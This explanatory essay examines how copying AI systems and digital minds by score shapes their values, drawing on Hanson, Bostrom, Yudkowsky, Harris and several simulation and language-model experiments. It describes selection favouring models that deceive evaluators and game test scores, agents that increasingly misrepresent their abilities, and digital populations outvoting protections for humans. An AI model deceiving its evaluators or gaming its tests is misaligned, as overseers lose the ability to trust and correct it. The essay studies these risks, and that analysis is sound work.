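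Hanson's main objection is that the complex institutions people build to overrule competition decay over time, a process he calls rot. He thinks a world government strong enough to control competition would probably also block settlement of other stars, since distant colonies would escape its control. He also expects that its slow decline would cause civilisation to decline too. Boudry and Friederich, who draw a comparison to domestication, are more optimistic about deliberate control of AI.

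Hanson's historical evidence comes from institutions run by people who age, die and are replaced by people with different aims. An institution staffed by fresh copies of tested templates would avoid some of those changes, so its decay is less certain than Hanson's examples suggest. But the copies would still become outdated, and updating them would again raise the question of what their successors value. *On Evolved Values* warns of the same problem. The only solution Hanson sees is to stop evolution or slow it greatly, and he thinks this would leave a stagnant civilisation keeping old values in a changing universe.

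In a note added later the same day, Hanson allows that there may be many stable arrangements, and that in some of them the behaviour that produces the most descendants might also serve other values. One such arrangement could be a world in which humans reliably reward protective templates with extra copies. Hanson cautions that the conditions for such an arrangement may be hard to maintain, and that the arrangement could drift towards supporting different values.

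## What happens in simulations and experiments that copy AI systems by score?

Humans can reward protective templates with extra copies only if they can tell which templates are protective. In practice they would rely on a score, such as a test result, a customer rating or a profit figure, and the score might not track what they care about. Researchers have studied copying by score in simulations and, since 2024, with language models.

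### Copying models by their test results

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) modelled a population of AI systems that an evaluator tests and then copies according to their results. The simulation has five versions of increasing complexity. The first three make exact copies, so they closely match the case of templates under strict reversion.

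Each simulated model holds a fixed number of beliefs. Each belief has two numbers, a signal for how good it looks on the test and a value for how much good it does in the world. The evaluator can't see the value. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. The term doesn't imply any intention to deceive.

In the simplest version, each generation works as follows:

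1. Each question on the test activates a small, random set of beliefs.
2. A model's score, F, is the average signal of its activated beliefs.
3. The program fills each place in the next generation by drawing a model at random, with chances proportional to e^(β × F).
4. It copies the chosen models exactly.

The number β sets the strength of selection. If β is 5, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 1.65 times as likely to fill any given place.

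Eicher varied the correlation between signal and value, and ran each setting 50 times. As the correlation rose from 0 to 1, the mean final value rose from −0.028 to 0.398, and the share of deceptive beliefs fell from 34.7% to zero. The final scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43, so an evaluator who saw only the scores could not have distinguished a correlation of 0 from a correlation of 1.

The Price equation explains this pattern, since the copying rate depends on the signal. If selection raises the average signal by 0.4, it should raise the average value by about 0.4 times the correlation between signal and value. The predicted rise is 0.4 for a perfect test and zero for a worthless one, close to what Eicher found. The slightly negative figure for the worthless test is probably chance, since the runs had a standard deviation of 0.12.

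Selection deserves only part of the credit for the fall in deception, because the populations didn't start out alike. For a correlation of ρ, the expected starting share of deceptive beliefs is:

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π

The deceptive share starts at 25% when the correlation is 0, about 17% when it is 0.5, 10% when it is 0.8 and zero when it is 1. A worthless test, with a correlation of 0, raised the share from 25% to 34.7% because it made beliefs with a positive signal more common, and half of those had negative value. With a perfect test, there were no deceptive beliefs to remove.

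Stronger selection made the populations settle faster but had little effect on where they ended up, because exact copying adds no new models to choose from. Across the selection strengths (β) that Eicher tried, the final value ranged only from 0.174 to 0.227 and the deceptive share from 19% to 21.4%.

### When good and bad templates score equally well

In the third version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs had an average value of 0.7 and an average signal of 0.7. Deceptive beliefs had the same average signal but an average value of −0.7. Neutral beliefs had an average value of 0.1 and an average signal of 0.2. The test could therefore distinguish neutral beliefs from the rest, but not benign beliefs from deceptive ones.

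When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of all beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% of the final population. When it supplied 50%, they made up 55.3%. The 10% covers only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 31.8% includes beliefs from any cluster that have a positive signal and a negative value. Many of the neutral cluster's beliefs meet that definition from the start because the cluster's average value is close to zero, so the first result does not show a threefold increase.

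The true starting share depends on how widely each cluster spreads around its average. The table below gives illustrative figures, assuming that the other two clusters split the remaining beliefs equally and that signal and value are independent within each cluster.

| Standard deviation within each cluster | Starting deceptive share, 10% cluster | Starting deceptive share, 50% cluster |
|---|---|---|
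| 0.3 | 23% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 51% |
| 1 | 26% | 40% |
| Eicher's final result | 32% | 55% |

On these assumptions, selection raised the deceptive share by six to nine percentage points in the first case, not 22. In the second case, it might have raised the share considerably or not at all. Eicher's finding that copying by score failed to remove deceptive beliefs that scored as well as benign ones is more secure. With a deceptive cluster of 30%, the population's average value ended at about zero.

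### Choosing one template from many

An operator choosing a template faces the same problem in a single step. Suppose the operator tests 100 candidates and runs only the highest scorer, and that scores and true protectiveness are both normally distributed. The winner's score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between score and protectiveness is 0.8, the winner's protectiveness will be about 2 standard deviations above average, and there is about a 0.1% chance that it is less protective than the average candidate. If the correlation is 0.3, the expected advantage falls to 0.75 standard deviations, and the chance that the winner is less protective than average rises to about 22%.

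If a firm uses a poor test to choose one template and starts 1,000 instances of it, they will all be equally good or bad, whereas hiring 1,000 people with an equally poor test will yield some bad employees and many good ones. Running several of the best candidates would spread the risk but also allow unequal copying.

### Adding mutation and better tests

Operators also create new variation when they update their templates. Eicher's fourth version represents this by randomly swapping some of a copy's beliefs for others. Under the strongest selection tested, this mutation raised the average final score from 0.698 to 0.962. But the average true value remained below zero, and fell from −0.058 to −0.083 as selection grew stronger. With a steady supply of new beliefs, selection continued to favour models that did better on the test without doing more good, much as it favours deception in Harris's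 model when deception is advantageous.

In the fifth version, Eicher let the evaluator respond. One change added questions aimed at deceptive beliefs that had become common. Another gradually increased the correlation between signal and value, as if evaluators were getting better at recognising what mattered. Compared with an unchanging test:

- New questions alone lowered true value by 0.060.
- Better recognition alone reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered scores by 0.101. It raised value by 0.048, though this could have been chance.
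- New questions, better recognition and mutation together raised value by 0.122 and reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points, with scores about the same as before.

Mutation can therefore help if the test is improving, because it supplies better models for the test to identify. This gives operators a reason to improve their tests before producing many new templates. Eicher tried each change alone and all three together, but not in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary. The simulation also assumes better recognition, which may be the hardest part to achieve in practice.

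Eicher's models gain or lose value from each belief separately, so many mildly good beliefs can make up for a bad one. This is a further limitation for questions of human protection, because a template's years of good behavior would not make up for helping to overthrow human property rights in a crisis.

### When copies are rewritten

In early experiments with language models, new agents received written strategies from earlier agents and changed them. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a donor game for 12 rounds. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In each round, one agent in a pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. No two agents were paired more than once, but donors could see how generous the recipient had recently been and how its earlier partners had behaved.

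The six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. All agents in a run used the same language model, so selection acted on the written strategies. Across five runs per model, average cooperation increased with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined with GPT-4o.

Small differences at the start may have had large effects. In the three Claude runs that developed cooperation, agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs that didn't. Vallinder and Hughes suggest there may be a threshold below which cooperation collapses, though five runs are too few to establish one.

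The researchers also noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors who advised them, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Some of the change may therefore have come from new agents rewriting the advice they received, which could not happen with exact copying.

To help separate the effect of rewriting from that of selection, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran their simulated market without payments, removing two agents at random each round and replacing them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. This might have been chance, since there were only ten runs, but rewriting could account for about half of the rise to 94% in the market that fined errors.

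Selection is a much clearer explanation for the fall in accuracy in the market that charged agents for each token. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy correlated with the number of tokens an agent wrote at 0.82, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. In Eicher's terms, the score was negatively correlated with value. Eicher tested only correlations between 0 and 1, but the same arithmetic implies that selection for a higher score makes the population worse when the correlation is negative.

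Agents can also change without selection between them. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying and colleagues had agents bid against one another for contracts and revise their own instructions as they competed. The agents increasingly misrepresented what they could do, and justified or played down their dishonesty. Reversion would interrupt this change if the revised instructions didn't pass to the next instance.

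### Copying whole models

The tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) came closer to copying templates, because each type of agent was a whole language model with a fixed prompt. The agents played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

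Payne and Alloui-Cros's main tournaments had 24 agents, two of each type. Ten types were simple programs, such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. The other two were language models from Google and OpenAI. After every agent had played every other, they multiplied the number of agents of each type by the square of its average score relative to the other types. They then rounded the results and adjusted the total back to 24. Each tournament had five phases, with four rounds of copying between them.

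The results depended heavily on how long matches lasted. With the more advanced models and a 10% chance of a match ending after each round, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini went from two agents to three and Google's gemini-2.5-flash stayed at two. The most successful type, a program that tries to identify its opponent's strategy, grew to seven. When the chance of ending was 75%, most matches lasted only one round, so agents could rarely punish a defector. Gemini cooperated on 2.2% of its moves and grew from two agents to 16. The OpenAI model cooperated on 95.7% of its moves and had disappeared by the third phase.

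Over that whole tournament, the two models had similar average scores of 2.207 and 2.171 points per move. But the OpenAI model played only in the first two phases, when there were still cooperators, while Gemini also played in the later phases, when nearly everyone defected. Two models can therefore have similar average scores over a whole tournament even when one is copied much more than the other.

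Rounding can hide differences too. When matches had a 25% chance of ending after each round, the number of agents of each type in the advanced-model tournament never changed. This may reflect rounding rather than a stable balance, because under the copying rule a type with two agents normally gains a third only if its score is at least 12% above average. A template that scored 5% above average would have stayed at two agents indefinitely. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so chance may have affected the results.

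In a separate tournament with 20 agents, three language models competed against random play and the program that identifies strategies. Each type started with four agents. Gemini ended with six, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku with five and the OpenAI model with three. All three language models cooperated on more than 92% of their moves.

### Copying fixed strategies

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) also used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but had language models write strategies in advance. For each model and style of prompt, the researchers turned 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies into programs. Each of 12 players had one of these three attitudes and used a random strategy of that kind in every match. After all players had met, a copy of one player replaced another, and players with better scores were more likely to be copied.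 This continued until only one attitude remained. The strategies never changed, so the experiment tested selection among fixed types.

Willis and colleagues began with four players of each of three attitudes, so aggression should have won 33% of the time if no attitude had an advantage. With the simplest prompt, it won 14% of 100 runs for ChatGPT-4o and 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Aggression did better when it was already common. With ChatGPT-4o's strategies, an aggressive player averaged 2.09 points per round against a cooperative one, while two cooperative players averaged 3 each. But against an aggressive opponent, an aggressive player averaged 1.81 and a cooperative one only 1.55. When eight of the 12 players were aggressive, all three attitudes had an expected score of about 1.94 points per round, and aggression won 66% of the runs, almost exactly its starting share. Unlike templates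 A and B in the earlier example, these types had no fixed copying advantage.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per setting. When the strategies started in equal numbers, cooperation won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutrality won most often in the other two. Aggression won between 2% and 27% of the time.

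Aggression won more often in all 12 combinations when each move had a 10% chance of being accidentally reversed. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes make deliberate exploitation harder to recognise and punish. Asking the models to criticise and improve their strategies also tended to help aggression. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggression's share of wins rose from 2% with the simplest prompt to 23% after this step.

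Each model wrote one set of 75 strategies for each prompt, and all 500 runs drew on that set, so more runs would make these percentages more precise without testing more strategies. The model that wrote the strategies also turned them into code, so differences between models may partly reflect programming ability.

### Small groups, large groups and large populations

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, moved from pairs to larger groups. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant based on one of three language models. Each assistant had instructions to act either for the group or selfishly. Users compared results and tended to copy the model and instructions of those who did better. Their assistants then drew a new strategy from a set that the model had already written. The simulations ran for 2,000 generations, with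 occasional random changes of model or instructions.

The assistants played three games. In the first, the program doubled what players contributed and shared it equally among everyone. In the second, everyone benefited if at least half of the group contributed. In the third, players harvested a resource that could run out. The table gives the results over the last 100 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare ranges from 0%, the worst possible total, to 100%, the best.

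| Game | Collective assistants, groups of 4 | Collective assistants, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared contributions | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Contributions with a threshold | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think small groups helped because chance sometimes put several collective assistants together, and those groups did well enough to attract imitators. If half of the population is collective, one in 16 groups of four will have only collective members, but almost no groups of 64 will. Contributors also lose more in large groups. In the first game, a contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64.

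*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) kept the groups the same size and changed the size of the population. In its game, six players each start with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. They keep what they have left if the group contributes at least 120 units in total, and otherwise may lose it all. Huynh and colleagues measured how five language models did in different combinations, then calculated which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more.

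A player who contributes less than the rest of its group earns more than they do, as long as the group has some chance of keeping its savings. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually paid its share for nine rounds and then stopped. The missing final payment often made the group miss the target. With a 90% risk of losing everything, groups met the target in 47% of games under selection, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random.

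In a population of 30, agents from failing groups also competed with agents from successful ones. At moderate and high risk, selection then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. At low risk, selection still favoured Qwen. The winner could also change when Huynh and colleagues removed a model or weakened selection.

When operators choose what to copy, the comparison group may therefore matter as much as the score. A firm that copies the best performer within each team could reward instances that take advantage of their teammates. Copying the best teams instead would avoid some of this. Huynh and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Celiktemel and colleagues, in which prompts became uncooperative under selection between individuals but stayed cooperative under selection between groups.

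### Cooperation with other AI systems and protection of humans

These experiments are useful evidence about selection among fixed types. A type's success can depend on how long interactions last, how often mistakes occur and which other types are present. But none of the games includes a human the agents could protect or harm.

Cooperation in these games means helping other AI agents, which might be bad for humans. Suppose two digital sellers play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high. The scores and copying would be the same as before, but the most cooperative template would harm human customers the most. Vallinder and Hughes raise the same concern about AI agents that represent competing firms.

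Inferring a model's values from how it plays is also risky. Huynh and colleagues included games with no risk of losing the savings, so contributing lowered the player's payoff and helped nobody. Four of the five models still contributed about as much as they did when the risk was high. When Huynh and colleagues reworded the instructions in neutral terms and added that only the player's own payoff mattered, average contributions in these games fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 20 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Selection for fair contributors might therefore favour a habit that depends on the prompt and could disappear in a different situation.

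A more relevant experiment would compare two equally capable templates, one of which gave up points whenever earning them would harm a human outside the game. Researchers could then measure how many fewer copies that template received because of its restraint, and whether rewards from humans made up for the loss.

Such an experiment would need to be much larger than most of these to detect a small disadvantage. In a population of 12, the size Willis and Zúñiga Bolívar used, a type that starts with four members and has a constant 1% copying advantage would take over in about 34.7% of runs, compared with 33.3% if it had no advantage. Even with 500 runs, chance typically shifts the result by about two percentage points, which is more than that difference. Yet in a large population, a 1% advantage is enough to overturn a protective majority.

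## Does the change stop once the most-copied template has won?

If operators choose only among templates they already have, the change eventually stops, as Fisher's theorem implies. In the earlier example, B's share rises until no copies of A are left to replace. On hardware with room for 1,000 instances, the expected number of A copies falls below one after about 187 rounds, and soon afterwards every instance is a copy of B. If several templates tied for the highest copying rate, they would all survive in the same ratio as at the start.

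The outcome therefore depends on which templates were in the set and on whether anyone adds to it.

### What selection can do with a fixed set

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that competition between things that copy themselves isn't enough to produce complex new adaptations. Perry Metzger had expected natural selection to continue wherever competitors for limited resources can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that we should ask how much selection there is, and used the Price equation to explain what the amount depends on.

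Stars undergo very weak selection. Those that burn out early are less likely to still exist, so the stars we see tend to be long-lived. But they don't pass their longevity on to new stars, so nobody expects them to develop internal machinery for burning longer. Selection works slightly better on companies, since badly run ones go bankrupt and successful ones sometimes found others. But a new company has different managers and may resemble its parent only loosely, so the effects of selection fade within a few generations.

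Genes can build complex organs because they last. Yudkowsky gives an error rate of one in 100 million per DNA letter per generation. In his example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and it is still intact when another gene that depends on it appears.

Under strict reversion, operators copy templates even more accurately than DNA is copied, and they replace the whole population every round. But no new template ever appears that could build on the last winner. We can measure the resulting limit in bits, where one bit of selection halves the number of possibilities. A template that starts with a share x can increase its share by a factor of at most 1/x, which is log₂(1/x) bits. B starts with 10% of the population, so taking over the rest requires about 3.3 bits. A template that starts as one instance in a million would require about 20. Yudkowsky describes complex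 features that take hundreds of bits to specify, far more than selection among fixed templates could supply.

A single step can still be disastrous. A reader made this point in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, using the example of tiny machines that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. A machine that lost the circuit would keep multiplying without needing complex new parts. Removing a template's concern for humans might also be much simpler than creating it.

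### Copies designed not to change

Nanotechnology researchers have considered how to build machines that copy themselves but can't evolve. One idea is to encrypt a replicator's control system so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of altering it. Bostrom cites a 1985 work by Eric Drexler in connection with this idea, and Yudkowsky discusses a similar proposal from the Foresight Institute. If changing one bit of the encrypted instructions scrambles all of them, an error can't produce a slightly different machine that still works.

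Assembly errors could still copy themselves, for example if a badly built robot arm built the next arm with the same flaw. Yudkowsky expects such errors to have little effect on how fast the machines multiply. He imagines one that cuts a machine's copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999.

Whether change continues also depends on the original design. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know how machines could evolve to become more complex, so he designed a self-copying machine that could withstand some mutations. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) discusses the opposite aim, designing replicators that can't evolve. It includes the observation that human designs tend to contain precise patterns that break easily, because designers make large leaps. Evolution proceeds by small changes, so its products tolerate them better.

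An emulated brain is a copy of one of those products. People often survive brain injuries with altered personalities, so a slightly corrupted emulation might still run but want different things. Operators can prevent this by comparing each copy with the original.

### Minds already bent on multiplying

Bostrom argues that preventing mutants would not solve the problem if the first population already contains minds bent on multiplying. He considers this a safe assumption for emulations of humans, because at least some people alive today would upload themselves if they could, make many copies, and give up leisure to make more. Prevention would work only if these people somehow disappeared from the population, and Bostrom sees no way for that to happen that is both practical and ethical.

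Even a template that starts as one instance in a million makes up half of the population after about 283 rounds if it has a 5% advantage per round. With daily resets, that takes a little over nine months. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument because his argument is about how new adaptations are built, while Bostrom's scenario needs only a desire that some people already have.

The objection is strongest if anyone can upload. An organisation that made every digital mind itself could test the founding templates and exclude any that wanted to multiply. Reversion would then preserve a good choice as firmly as a bad one. But the organisation would need reliable tests and would have to stop anyone else from starting a lineage. Bostrom gives prevention a supporting role where it takes little effort, is ethical, and addresses a clear harm, such as laws against building powerful AI systems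 that are hostile to human values.

### Where new templates come from

Operators have good reason to add templates, since old ones go out of date and an instance that has learned a job is worth saving. Bostrom lists other sources of new variants that error correction can't prevent. Minds could exchange components that behave unexpectedly together, gain abilities that change what they want, or change through ordinary growth or contact with new ideas. Preventing all of this might require a completely static society that bans experimentation and enhancement, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself.

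Shulman expects operators to seek out variation. They could train many copies in different ways and build the next template from the best. They could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most of these alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but operators could delete those copies and reuse the hardware. Some discoveries would also help unrelated emulations, while others would work only on the lineage that produced them. The more common these lineage-specific discoveries are, the further ahead a lineage willing to run such experiments could get.

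Repeated rounds of testing and selection can move values much further than one round. Suppose that among altered copies, productivity and concern for humans have a correlation of −0.1, so the more productive copies tend to care slightly less about humans. An operator who tests 20,000 copies once and keeps the most productive gets a template about 4 standard deviations above average in productivity and 0.4 standard deviations below average in concern for humans.

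If the operator instead tests 1,000 copies in each of 20 generations, starting each from the previous winner, every generation adds about 3.2 standard deviations of productivity and removes about 0.32 standard deviations of concern. With the same number of tests, the total loss of concern is about 6.5 standard deviations. This calculation assumes that every generation varies as widely as the first and that the changes add up. These assumptions are unlikely to hold indefinitely.

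Bostrom suggests that before upgrading itself, an emulation could appoint a copy of itself as overseer, with the power to reverse the changes within a fixed period if they seem to be for the worse. Operators could use an old template to judge its proposed replacement in the same way. This would catch a large change more easily than a long series of small ones. Always taking the overseer from the original template would address that weakness, but the template would become less able to judge as it went out of date.

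A new environment can restart selection even if nobody creates a new template. Bostrom points out that laws, institutions and other people's attitudes partly determine which types reproduce most. If A had fallen to 1% of the population and a new law then gave it a 5% advantage over B, it would return to 90% in about 139 rounds, the same number its decline had taken. An operator with a saved file of A and a reason to run it could restore it in one round, even if no instances of A were still running.

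### Programs that design their successors

Harris considers a case where new templates never stop arriving because AI systems design their own successors. A successor may have little in common with the system that designed it, and returning to an earlier program is practically impossible. Harris therefore models the possible programs as an infinite tree that starts from one program, with each branch leading to a possible successor and none leading back.

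Each round has two parts:

1. Every program proposes successors. The probability that program m proposes program n is Q(n, m), which depends on m's code and which humans can't control.
2. Humans decide how much computing power to give each program's successors. This amount is the program's fitness, f(m).

If y(m) is the current amount of program m, the amount of program n in the next round is:

y′(n) = sum over all m of Q(n, m) × f(m) × y(m)

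Fitness need not rise in this model. Suppose every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is slightly worse than its designer. Humans then have no better program to choose, so average fitness falls every round and may approach zero. Harris notes that a temporary decline could be a necessary step towards something better.

A program's long-run success depends on its descendants as well as its own fitness. Harris measures this with a "lineage exponent". If F₀ is the program's own fitness and F₁, F₂ and so on are the average fitness of its descendants in later rounds, the exponent is the value that the following expression approaches as the number of rounds, s, grows:

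(F₀ × F₁ × … × Fₛ₋₁)^(1/s)

Suppose program P has a fitness of 1.2 but its descendants have 1.0, while program R has a fitness of 1.0 and its descendants have 1.1. P is ahead after one round, but R's lineage is larger after three and stays ahead. An operator who compared only the two original programs would wrongly expect P to win. Biologists have found a similar effect in viruses, where a type with higher fitness can lose to one with lower fitness whose mutated offspring do better.

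Harris proves that no descendant can have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, so a bad design decision can permanently limit a lineage. In one example, the first program has a fitness of 1 and is equally likely to design a successor with a fitness of 1.5 or 0.5. The size of the possible change then halves with each generation. Descendants of the better successor can approach a fitness of 2, but those of the worse one can never exceed 1. Over time, every lineage that has taken a step down loses its share of the population to those that have improved at every step.

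### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest value that programs in the tree can reach or come arbitrarily close to, provided two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more locked copies.

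Suppose the maximum fitness is 2 and η is 10%. Once there is a locked program with a fitness above 1.9, its line multiplies by more than 1.9 every round. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs with a higher fitness turn at least a tenth of their successors into locked copies, so the rest multiply by at most 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. The locked programs above 1.9 therefore take over. The same reasoning works for 1.99 or any other value just below 2.

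Under a weaker condition, where every program has a 10% chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself but that successor isn't locked, fitness can rise and fall indefinitely. Harris can then guarantee only that the long-run geometric average of fitness won't fall below 10% of the maximum.

Harris doesn't discuss reversion, but a locked copy is much like a template under strict reversion. His result suggests that exact copying prevents new adaptations if no new designs arrive, but that if they keep arriving, it preserves each improvement in copying until a better one appears, and so helps selection reach the maximum.

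Values could keep changing even after fitness stops rising. Harris notes that one can construct two competing lineages whose fluctuations keep the population from settling on either, even with locking. If fitness has no upper limit, locking doesn't even guarantee that low-fitness programs become rare, because a new design could outnumber everything before it while many of its own successors were useless.

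How much humans benefit from high fitness depends on what they reward. Harris shows that if the average usefulness of programs varies smoothly with their fitness, the population's expected usefulness settles at the level typical of the fittest programs. For protective templates, this would mean the final level of protection depends on how protective the most-copied designs are. A high average is also little reassurance if one bad program could cause a catastrophe.

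Harris's result on deception follows from the same theorem. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of two parts: up to 1.9 from ability and up to 0.1 from deceiving human evaluators. A program reaches the maximum of 2 only if both parts are as high as possible. Locking drives average fitness towards 2, so it favours maximum deception as well as maximum ability. Reducing how much deception adds to fitness might slow this down, but would not change the result as long as deception still added something.

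This proof assumes that ability and deception develop independently. If deceiving evaluators took effort away from useful work, the fittest programs might not deceive anyone. The same mathematics could favour programs that protect humans, if the rewards humans gave them outweighed the disadvantages of doing so. Harris acknowledges that the model is extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form alliances or merge their code, and they don't change how they design successors in response to their rivals or to humans.

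### Language models that copy themselves

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested selection on very small language models that reproduced by training their own successors. Each model had memorised a text, its genome. When prompted, it wrote out the genome, which the computer ran as a program to train a new model on the same text. The mistakes a model made while writing were the mutations.

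Over three generations, 43 of the first version's 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 were mutants, and all of them failed because even a small error usually breaks computer code. Hintze then built a version whose settings could change without breaking the program. It was deliberately poor at copying itself, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

A population of 100 of these models competed for 16 generations. Each could use 40 trillion calculations for its own training and its offspring, and each offspring required one trillion. The original model used 15.6 trillion on training, which left enough for 24 offspring. Most offspring in the early generations couldn't reproduce, and at one point only seven of the 100 models could.

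Two mutations then swept the population. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings. One made the network slightly wider, and a model that carried it produced 12 exact copies among 21 offspring, compared with 2 among 24 for the original. The other raised the learning rate, and a model with both mutations produced 21 exact copies among 25 offspring. By the last generation, the average rate of exact copying was 92%, and all 88 models that could reproduce had both mutations in their ancestry.

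This was only one population, and different mutations might have arisen in another. But the improvement makes sense, because a model whose copies fail leaves few descendants. Selection can favour exact copying itself, which gives reversion another way to spread.

In an earlier run with a very different result, Hintze selected for the wrong thing by choosing parents according to how few resources they used in training. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

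Hintze also followed individual lineages that carried extra information. One carried instructions for playing a simple game, and Hintze selected the offspring that played best. After 107 steps, the lineage could play perfectly. Another carried 100 facts that didn't affect selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated, and the model answered only 84 of the 100 questions about them correctly. Values that don't affect copying could also gradually be lost if each new template were an imperfect copy of the last.

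In some populations, evolution stopped by itself. Hintze let models copy their weights directly and run a program that randomly changed them. The experiment ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, most populations died out as harmful changes accumulated, but in 12, a mutation disabled the instruction that altered the weights. The models that no longer mutated took over because none of their offspring had fatal errors, and those populations then stopped changing.

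Selection can therefore stop new templates from being added without anyone planning it. But Hintze's populations stopped evolving before they became good at the game they were scored on, and they had no outside competitors. A firm that stopped improving its templates could lose business to one that kept improving its own.

New templates may also lose part of what the old ones contained. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, a small, professionally built language model, train a successor on about two billion tokens of its own output. The successor learned to copy the genome almost perfectly, but on tests of knowledge and reasoning it kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. It differed most from its parent on texts unlike those the parent produced unprompted. If values are lost in the same way, norms that matter only in rare crises could be among the first to disappear.

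Hintze suggests that a language model could avoid both problems by copying its weights exactly and then training the copy further on a text that each generation inherits and changes. Nobody has tested this as a form of evolution, but operators would do something similar whenever they let an instance learn and saved it as a new template.

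## When does a falling share put humans at risk?

Humans come to harm when someone takes their property, repeals their rights or lets them starve. A falling share of protective digital minds makes this more likely only if human protection depends on the mix of minds.

### Two senses of being outcompeted

In the earlier example, the indifferent template B has a 5% copying advantage, which eventually reduces the protective template A from 90% of the population to 1%. A still has all 900 of its instances if the population can grow, but only about ten if the hardware is full.

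Bostrom distinguishes two possible outcomes for "eudaemonic" agents, minds that remain conscious and value things like friendship and art for their own sake. Rivals could gradually acquire their resources until the eudaemonic agents died out, as usually happens when one species displaces another. Or rivals could grow faster, and the eudaemonic agents would live on, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but with an ever smaller fraction of the world's population and wealth.

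Bostrom doubts that the second outcome would last. Powerful rivals might rob the eudaemonic agents in a coup or a series of minor assaults, or persuade governments to pass laws that favour the rivals. Both sides could steal, but he expects resources to flow towards the more productive side.

He thinks the second outcome would be a disaster even without theft, because the rivals would consume space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Strict property rights would protect only what those agents already owned. The agents could try to settle new territory, but more efficient rivals would eventually get there first.

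Humans might do better than this, since they don't need most of the universe to live well. Bostrom allows that other minds could be beneficial if they take a larger fraction of resources but also increase the total. Suppose humans and protective minds hold 90% of an economy worth 100, and later 1% of an economy worth 100,000. Their wealth grows from 90 to 1,000, so they are better off for as long as they can keep it.

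### Votes and welfare claims

When digital minds vote, a template's share of the population determines its share of the vote. Suppose every digital mind has one vote, with no special limits on copies. A's instances always vote to keep a rule that protects humans, and B's always vote against it. If the rule needs two thirds of the vote to survive, it fails after about 31 rounds. If a simple majority can repeal it, it fails after about 45 rounds. It fails after about 59 rounds if repeal takes two thirds of the vote, and after about 68 if repeal takes three quarters. With daily restarts, the strongest of these protections lasts little more than five weeks longer than the weakest.

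B's instances might not bother to vote on a rule they don't care about. But human property can be taxed, so even an indifferent mind could have a reason to vote against human rights if it would receive some of the proceeds.

Human votes would help much more if the digital population were limited. Suppose 1,000 humans always vote with A. If the digital population keeps growing, B outvotes them after about 60 rounds instead of 45. If the hardware holds only 1,000 instances, B can never do better than a tie.

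Welfare claims could also leave humans with little, even if nobody wished them harm. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income that goes wherever it does the most good. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, an impartial official would have a strong case for spending it on the digital minds.

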